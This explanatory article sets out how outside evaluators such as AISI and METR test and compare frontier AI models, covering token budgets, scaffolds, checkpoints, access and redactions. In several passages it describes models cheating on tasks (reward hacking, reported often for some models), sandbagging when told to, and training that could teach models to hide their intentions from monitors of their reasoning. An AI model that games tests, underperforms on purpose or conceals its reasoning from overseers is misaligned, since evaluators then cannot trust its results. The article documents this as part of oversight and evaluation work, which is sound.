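# Testing Frontier AI Models Across Developers: How AISI and METR Check Capability Claims

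## Who tests frontier models, and what developers claim

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train and sell them. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document with the results of its own tests, including how many software problems the model solved, how well it answered biology questions and whether it could break into a computer. Many of the published figures about what AI can do come from these cards.

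The developer chooses the tests, the settings, and the rival models to compare with its own. These choices can mislead readers even when the developer acts in good faith. Suppose two developers report results on the same benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them), and their models are equally good, each with a 40% chance of solving any given task in one attempt. The first developer allows one attempt per task and reports 40%. The second allows five and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all five fail with probability 0.6⁵, about 8%, so the second developer reports 92%. The real gap would be smaller, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. But a reader who notices the difference in settings in a footnote still can't correct for it, because neither developer has published its score under the other's setting.

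A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs its loop of actions. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares the strongest models in a bare scaffold with the strongest models in the best scaffolds built by outsiders, using SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software engineering problems. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model in a bare scaffold did not match the previous generation in a good one. A developer that tested its new model in a bare scaffold, but copied a rival's older score from a better one, could therefore make a better model look worse. The gap had narrowed in the institute's latest tests, though the institute could not tell whether scaffolds had stopped mattering or the benchmark had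 become too easy.

In a cross-developer evaluation, one evaluator applies its own test to models from two or more developers, under stated and comparable conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the American nonprofit METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do much of this work in public.

### The outside evaluators

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is publicly funded and has more than 100 technical staff. AISI tests whether models can find flaws in computer code, help with dangerous chemistry and biology, or complete simplified tasks in AI research and in copying themselves to other machines. It also attacks the safeguards that developers build into models and studies effects on users, such as persuasion. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament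 in October 2026 that such a body is needed because the government cannot rely only on the companies that build these systems to assess their risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

AISI nevertheless relies on those companies for access to their models. It is not a regulator, and as of mid-November 2026 the UK had not put it on a statutory footing. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of any statutory power to obtain models among ten gaps in the country's framework, and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. The government has so far made a general promise to legislate "wherever necessary", in a speech by the minister, Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

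In September 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models, Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Washington had dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph account in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

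METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, mostly in software and AI research. It is funded by donations and has no legal powers. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. These companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies whose claims it checks. Its work now goes beyond testing models. In October 2026 it assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which nobody could have done from outside the company.

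The third evaluator has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre is still better known as CAISI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The remit also includes assessing the models of foreign adversaries and guarding American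 technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

CAISI is small and currently unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. One director lost the job within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026), and the head of NIST has been standing in. In October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that politics or the industry's interests will bias the centre's findings, while others expect the move to give it more influence and perhaps more money. A bill to write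 the centre into law cleared a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The larger problem for checking developers' figures is that CAISI has stopped publishing its test reports, so nobody outside government can use them to correct a public claim. In August, Congress began asking why publication had stopped. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

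None of the three can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. They can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download and run the parameters. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, after the Chinese developer Z.ai released it in June 2026. AISI has also tested it.

### From first tests to a trends report

AISI began testing frontier models in November 2023. According to an online encyclopedia entry, *US AI Safety Institute*, its American counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI the following August, and the two institutes then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first joint evaluation by the two governments. The exercise showed that governments could share the work, but it did not by itself compare Anthropic's model with OpenAI's.

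In March 2025, METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* replaced the percentage score with the length of task a model could finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This length is easier to picture than a percentage, which means little outside its own benchmark, and it lets readers compare models released years apart on one chart. METR found that it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

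AISI adopted the method for its own cyber tests and used it in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of two years of testing. By then AISI had studied more than 30 systems.

### One small task

One example can explain most of the field's vocabulary. An evaluator sets up a small simulated computer with a faulty login program and puts a file containing a secret phrase behind the login. The task is to find the fault, get in, and report the phrase.

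A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task, when it runs inside a scaffold that passes its commands to the machine and returns the output. The evaluator sets a token budget, which is the most text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). The evaluator also records the checkpoint, the exact saved version of the model, because several may exist under one product name. The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The evaluator may rewrite the instructions, add a tool, or raise the budget.

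To measure how hard the task is, the evaluator times security professionals doing it. If they need 40 minutes, that is the human baseline. Timing people is expensive, and for its cyber tasks AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long each would take, which are weaker evidence than measured times.

The agent makes ten attempts, AISI's usual number for each task and model, and succeeds in six. The evaluator can estimate the model's time horizon from results on many such tasks, ranging from a few minutes to many hours long. The time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, so a model with a 40-minute horizon might finish a 40-minute task in two minutes.

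An agent that passes six times may not have broken in six times. In two of those runs, for example, it might have found the phrase in a log that the evaluator forgot to delete. This is reward hacking, or cheating, in which a model passes by a route that the task's designers did not intend or had expressly forbidden. The opposite concern is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but as of late 2025 it had no evidence of models trying it unprompted.

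Eventually, every new model gets a perfect score on a given test, and the test can no longer distinguish between models. This is called saturation, and the evaluator then needs something harder. One option is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. Another is to combine many tests of varying difficulty into one score, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR does with its METR Capability Index (MCI).

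### Levels, rankings and trends

Developers and evaluators can use results like these to support three different kinds of claim, and a test that is good enough for one kind may be useless for another.

A claim about a model's level of capability is a claim that it can do a particular thing. AISI made one when it reported that by mid-2025 the best models completed software tasks of an hour or more over 40% of the time, against under 5% in late 2023. Success is stronger evidence about a level than failure. If an agent really broke into a simulated computer, no later finding will change the fact that it can. If it failed, the evaluator may have given it a poor scaffold or too small a budget. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do, so its figures are better evidence of what models can do than of what they can't.

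A claim that a model "beats Y" is a ranking. Underestimating both models does not distort the ranking if the underestimate is the same for both, but this is hard to ensure because a scaffold that suits one developer's model may suit another's badly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's best-known publication, states that it is not meant to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Its capability charts track the best result so far from any company's model, so they cannot show whether Anthropic's latest model is ahead of OpenAI's.

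AISI ranks broad groups of models. It found that recent open-weight models performed about as well in its cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was 6 to 10 months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other people's data on general ability and put the gap at 4 to 8 months in late 2025. These ranges overlap, but a developer of open-weight models would have an incentive to quote the one with the smallest gap.

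A trend claim is that ability doubles every so many months. If the time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, it is h₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months. Some errors that would make a level claim wrong don't affect the doubling time. If the experts guessed every task to be half as long as it really is, h₀ is wrong by a factor of two but d does not change. A trend is weak evidence about any one company, because different developers can hold the record at different times, and the trend can continue even if one of them has stopped improving.

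Trend estimates depend heavily on the period they cover. In December 2025 AISI put the doubling time of the time horizon for cyber tasks at roughly eight months, which it described as an upper bound. Testing it published in May 2026 gave five months, counting from late 2024, and most of the newest models were well above even that trend line, according to the minister's September statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026), *Artificial intelligence update*. The two figures are consistent because the second covers a later and apparently faster period. But over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies the time horizon by 8, while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 28.

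## Getting access and choosing which models to compare

An evaluator can test only the models it can access, and its conclusions depend on how much the developer lets it see. Access ranges from using the same website as any customer to working in the developer's offices.

### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public interface, the website or API that a developer sells to everyone. The evaluator needs no special permission from the developer, and the developer has no say in the findings. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR wrote three of them, all about Chinese open-weight models, without any involvement from the developer.

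Testing through the public interface shows what customers can get a model to do, which isn't always all it can do. If a model refuses to attack a simulated computer, the evaluator may not know whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. The evaluator also has to wait until the model is released, which is too late for the findings to affect the release decision.

An evaluator with early access to a model can raise concerns while the developer can still delay the launch. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). But a time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, so access that begins three days before launch is too late to complete one before release.

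Developers can also give evaluators a version of the model with the safeguards switched off. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. If the railfree version fails a task, refusal is a much less likely explanation, so the failure is better evidence that the model lacks the skill. The difference between the two versions' scores indicates how much capability the safeguards block. A railfree score also suggests what someone who got around the safeguards could do with the model, but it doesn't describe the product customers use.

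The evaluator may also ask to see the model's reasoning. Current models usually write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The raw text can reveal whether a model is failing on purpose or has found a way to cheat. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. In separate experiments, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it.

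A developer can spoil this evidence during training. If it penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Testing can't reliably show whether this happened, so the evaluator has to ask the developer.

For GPT-5, METR put such questions in an "assurance checklist", which OpenAI answered. The answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning weren't misleading. Outsiders can't judge the answers as well as METR could. Sato, who works at METR, wrote in an online comment that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language and some details from its public report, but that this didn't affect its conclusions. METR has kept using the method, and OpenAI updated its answers to a later METR questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such answers are still only the developer's word, although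 making a specific false statement to an evaluator is probably riskier for a company than saying nothing.

To check such answers, an evaluator needs access inside the company. For the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners who work inside banks.

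An evaluator with this access can examine the developer's systems and statements as well as its models. METR and Redwood Research, for example, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, and found some. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting production, but METR has not verified this.

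Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is another example, because METR could compare the public version with the private one. According to the public version, AI had "not yet" sped up research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, which it could not have learned by testing Claude.

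### Several checkpoints under one name

After publishing its first results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint that did better on its cyber tests and became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that big jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases".

Anyone comparing developers therefore has to know which checkpoint produced each score. AISI's first and later results both carry the name Mythos Preview, but the model's lead over a rival depends on which results the reader uses. METR's published list has an entry for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", so a reader who compares METR's figure with AISI's later results may be comparing two different checkpoints. The same problem arises if a developer keeps training after the outside test and reports only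 the final checkpoint in its system card. Some of the difference between the two reports would then come from the extra training, and a reader could mistake it for a disagreement between the testers.

### Who can edit the findings

Access to secrets usually comes with conditions on what the evaluator can publish. These conditions mattered a great deal in METR's study of AI research and development (R&D), *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that METR set out to determine whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

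METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

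METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Access made a difference here, because adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR also guessed that AI was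 responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not describe, for example, estimates of algorithmic progress or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

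Readers can therefore check some conclusions much better than others. METR published its alternative analyses of the benchmark scores, which give results from 1.1 to 2.9, so a sceptic can argue for a figure below two. But Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. The public can only decide how far to trust METR on that point, and even METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

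The House of Commons committee that examined the UK's framework for AI asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. Anthropic's reply, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to hand over the unredacted report or the missing information. It accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Mowshowitz has backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

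Terms like these vary a lot, even between projects with the same developer. In October 2026 METR also published a lighter review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed this review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| METR project | What developers could do | What happened |
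|---|---|---|
| METR's four-developer pilot, early 2026 | Leave silently, or redact their own non-public information, but not block the final report | Developers removed some supporting details. METR flagged redactions only where it judged them highly relevant |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review the post, and legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | METR changed no conclusions |
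| Jurkovic and colleagues' review, October 2026 | Veto it or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

The extent of a developer's rights to veto or redact a review is a poor guide to how much it will remove. Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed, but cut heavily where METR had used commercially sensitive data. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October for METR's embedded team, it has no veto and can require redactions only within categories fixed in advance, but Anthropic decides whether material falls into those categories.

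### Gaps in coverage

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating its list as "a complete record of the most capable models". METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that inform judgments about the risks of autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. After its 8 May 2026 update, the list named Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a measurement.

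These omissions can mislead anyone who uses the list to rank developers. METR had just added Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but its newest OpenAI entry was GPT-5.4, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI was well behind. AISI had tested both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and found that both far exceeded its earlier trend in cyber tasks. At least some of the apparent gap could have come from METR's choice of which models to test first.

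The gaps are also systematic. METR publishes a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. This rule is sensible, but it makes a firm figure least likely for the models that are hardest to measure, which are often the strongest. On the tasks METR was using in May, it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In June, it did not consider any of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because they depended so heavily on how it treated the model's frequent cheating.

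Developers also create gaps. The public knows that Anthropic chose to leave AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. But any participant in METR's four-developer pilot could withdraw without the public learning of it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four on capabilities or safety, so the pilot produced no public ranking even though METR had access to all four developers' internal models.

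Missing models weaken claims about trends less than they weaken rankings. When AISI left out any single model from before Mythos Preview, its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

### The independence objection

An evaluator that depends on developers for access has a reason to keep them happy. A reader commented under METR's post about the pilot that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR largely agrees. It said it had offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it needed good working relationships. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. In the Anthropic assessment, it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

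People also move between evaluators and developers. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict.

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but developers give it free use of their models, which would be expensive to replace. AISI is one of METR's donors, so the two evaluators are not entirely independent of each other.

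METR can also point to its policy of publishing results regardless of who made the model. If METR applies this policy consistently, a developer can't have a disappointing time horizon withheld just by asking. METR has also criticised companies that give it access. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not "adequately" support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

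These replies work best for tests of public models, which METR can run and publish whether or not the developer likes the result. They are weaker for assessments inside a company. The payment rules don't stop a developer from declining to invite METR back, and a record of published criticism can't show what METR chose not to write. METR said the public should not rely on its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

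More independence would not fix everything, either. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict rests on judgment that outsiders can't inspect. On this view, publishing more of the evidence matters more than finding a better evaluator. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that outsiders may also need the model's parameters to repeat a test.

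### Questions to ask about a comparison

A reader who meets a claim that one developer's model beats another's can start with four questions.

- Which version of each model did the evaluator test? A product name is not enough. Without the checkpoint or at least the test date, a small lead could come from one developer supplying a later version.
- Which safeguards were on? A model with its safeguards on may lose to a railfree rival only because it refused some of the tasks.
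- Who chose the models? If a developer's newest model is missing, the reader should find out whether the evaluator lacked time, couldn't get a reliable figure or never received access.
- Who could edit or block the report, and did they? If the evaluator says nothing about its terms, the reader can't assume that it had a free hand.

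## Setting equal test conditions

An evaluator comparing two models has to decide what counts as an equal test. It can give both models the same scaffold and token budget, or it can find the setup in which each model performs best.

If two models use the same scaffold, the scaffold's quality can't explain why one scored higher. But identical conditions may still suit one model better. For example, one developer might train its model to edit files with a special tool, while another trains its model on an ordinary command line. If the evaluator gives both models only the command line, the first may waste tokens on edits it would normally make in one step, and its score will then partly reflect the missing tool.

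Trying to get the best performance from each model brings its score closer to the most it can do, which matters more to someone worried about what a skilled user could do with it. But the score then also depends on the evaluator's skill. An evaluator that has worked with one developer's models for years may know which instructions help them, and know much less about a new developer's models. Readers can check a token budget if the evaluator states it, but they have no similar way to check whether the evaluator tried equally hard with both models.

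METR leans towards best effort, while AISI holds conditions fixed in the cyber tests it uses to track trends.

### How METR runs an evaluation

METR starts by setting up access to the model and learning how it behaves. For an unreleased model, this involves restricting who can use it and debugging unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's API. For an open-weight model, METR has to choose a hosting company that runs the model correctly and reliably, since a faulty host could make the model look weaker than it is. The host must also retain no data, because METR keeps some of its tasks private.

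METR then tries the model on a small "dev set" of tasks and chooses a scaffold. The options include ReAct (a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result) and Claude Code and Codex (the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models). METR also fixes spurious failures at this stage, such as those that occur when a model writes commands in a format the scaffold can't read.

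METR scores models on a separate, larger set of tasks. If it tuned the scaffold on these tasks, it could choose settings that happened to suit them, and the score would be too high. Keeping the tuning and test tasks separate prevents this, but it doesn't ensure that METR finds an equally good setup for every model.

METR makes six independent runs of each test task, or about 1,000 runs in all, each with a token limit and a time limit. It needs several runs because models are inconsistent. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of them, failed every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

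The runs should take about a day, but METR has to restart some of them when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. It then reviews the runs for reward hacking and checks whether the model had enough tokens, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The token check is important to METR's idea of fairness. In its original time-horizon paper, METR set token limits high enough for success rates to level off. If they do level off, it doesn't matter much that one model used three times as many tokens as another, because neither would have gained from more. But in a July research note on measures of ability, METR (2026) pointed out that a score "at the plateau" is not well defined if success rates never level off.

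### AISI's token cap

AISI's narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. It acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do.

AISI accepts this because it wants to compare models over time, and because the newest models would otherwise pass almost everything. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. If a model doesn't fail, AISI can't estimate the task length at which it would start to, so it can't calculate a time horizon without the cap.

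A cap of 2.5 million tokens is generous for short tasks but tight for long ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compared the tokens that agents needed with the time that skilled people needed, using AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks. Agents use thousands of tokens on work that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A model that fails a ten-hour task under this cap may simply have run out of tokens.

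The token cap also limits newer models more than older ones. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An increase of that size would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

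This weakens the case for using the cap to measure progress. A fixed cap makes results from different years comparable, but it shows only the trend in what models can do with 2.5 million tokens. A government that wants to know how quickly well-funded attackers are gaining ability needs the trend at large budgets, which is faster.

### What larger budgets add

AISI and the security company Irregular ran older and newer models on some of their private cyber tasks with much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points.

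In symbols, if a model succeeds at rate s₀ with a budget of B₀ tokens and gains k points per doubling, its success rate with B tokens is

s(B) = s₀ + k × log₂(B/B₀).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so k, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 points. Another 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens, and 5.4 more would require 200 million. The formula must eventually fail because no model can succeed more than 100% of the time, but it explains why a small budget can be misleading and why removing the error takes so many more tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

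Even at the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid only about $10 per run on average, and always less than $60. But 1,000 such runs on one model would cost about $10,000.

AISI's two cyber ranges need even larger token budgets. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI ran the ranges with up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that. METR quotes the researchers who studied the ranges as saying that newer models are more efficient with tokens and likely to have "deeper specialist capabilities". If so, a larger token budget alone would not bring an older model level with a newer one.

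The best evidence on whether this holds outside cybersecurity comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026). They tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same scaffold, prompts and budgets for all six. Each model attempted each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. The researchers then measured how much the models gained from budgets above the level that evaluators typically use.

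| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
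| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Tokens still matter in software tests, where the gains are small because evaluators already use large budgets. AISI reports a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens on the two software benchmarks together. HealthBench's typical budget is tiny, but the models gained almost nothing from hundreds of times more tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

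Tests with the same token budget can still differ greatly. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, which raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 9 points when the models weren't told whether each answer was right, and by 25 points when they were. The researchers also calculated the effect of splitting one attempt's budget among ten shorter attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average success rate on HealthBench rose from 50% to 78%, but on FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Two evaluators could therefore both accurately report a budget of 10 million tokens and still disagree about which model was better.

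### When the ranking reverses

The token budget can determine which model scores higher. In a hypothetical test of two models on 100 cyber tasks, Model A solves 40% and Model B solves 24% with 1 million tokens per task. Each time the budget doubles, Model A gains 2 percentage points and Model B gains 6, perhaps because Model B is better at detecting its errors and trying again.

| Budget per task (tokens) | Model A | Model B |
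|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 24% |
| 4 million | 44% | 36% |
| 16 million | 48% | 48% |
| 64 million | 52% | 60% |

Model B starts 16 points behind Model A and closes the gap by 4 points each time the token budget doubles, so the two score the same after four doublings, at 16 million tokens. Model A's developer could quote the first row and Model B's developer the last. Both results would be accurate, and both developers could say they gave the two models equal budgets.

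The evaluator should report the whole curve. It doesn't need separate runs for every budget. It can run each attempt up to 64 million tokens and record the point at which the model solves the task. The score at any smaller budget t is then

S(t) = (attempts solved within t tokens) / (all attempts).

McFadyen and colleagues built their curves in this way. The evaluator can plot S(t) for both models, with the budget on a logarithmic scale, and write: "Model A solves more tasks below about 16 million tokens, and Model B solves more above that, up to the 64 million we tested." If a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, its last score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

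The plot also needs error bars. If each model attempts each of 100 tasks once, and the two models' results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 7 points. Model B's 8-point lead at 64 million tokens could easily be luck, and the true crossing point could be far from 16 million. The evaluator should also give the number of attempts behind each part of the curve, because long runs are often fewer. In one set of range results, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens for each of three models, but only 5 up to 100 million.

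Curves of this kind assume that a model behaves the same way whatever its budget. METR notes that people work differently depending on whether they expect to have a day or a week, and that ideally both humans and agents would know their budget in advance. An agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might hurry and do better than the first 1 million tokens of a longer run suggest. The curves also assume that a correct answer counts once the model has found it, even if the model later changes its mind. This makes sense if the user can check answers, for example by running the code, but it is too generous if nobody would know which of several answers was right.

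Rankings of real models have reversed when the token limit changed. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open-weight models on three sets of questions with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On school mathematics problems with a 256-token limit, Meta's LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 49%. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 92% and no other model scored above 81%.

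These are small models answering short questions, so the result may not carry over to frontier agents given millions of tokens. Some of the reversals also happened because models were cut off before they had answered. On a harder mathematics test, GPT-OSS narrowly led at the largest budget when every question counted, but Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B led on the questions that all four models had finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider both rankings legitimate, since one measures which models can answer within the limit and the other is closer to measuring which can answer given enough tokens. Among frontier models, AISI found that the gap between newer and older models widens as the budget grows. This effect, also seen in the invented example, reverses a ranking only when the model that gains more starts behind.

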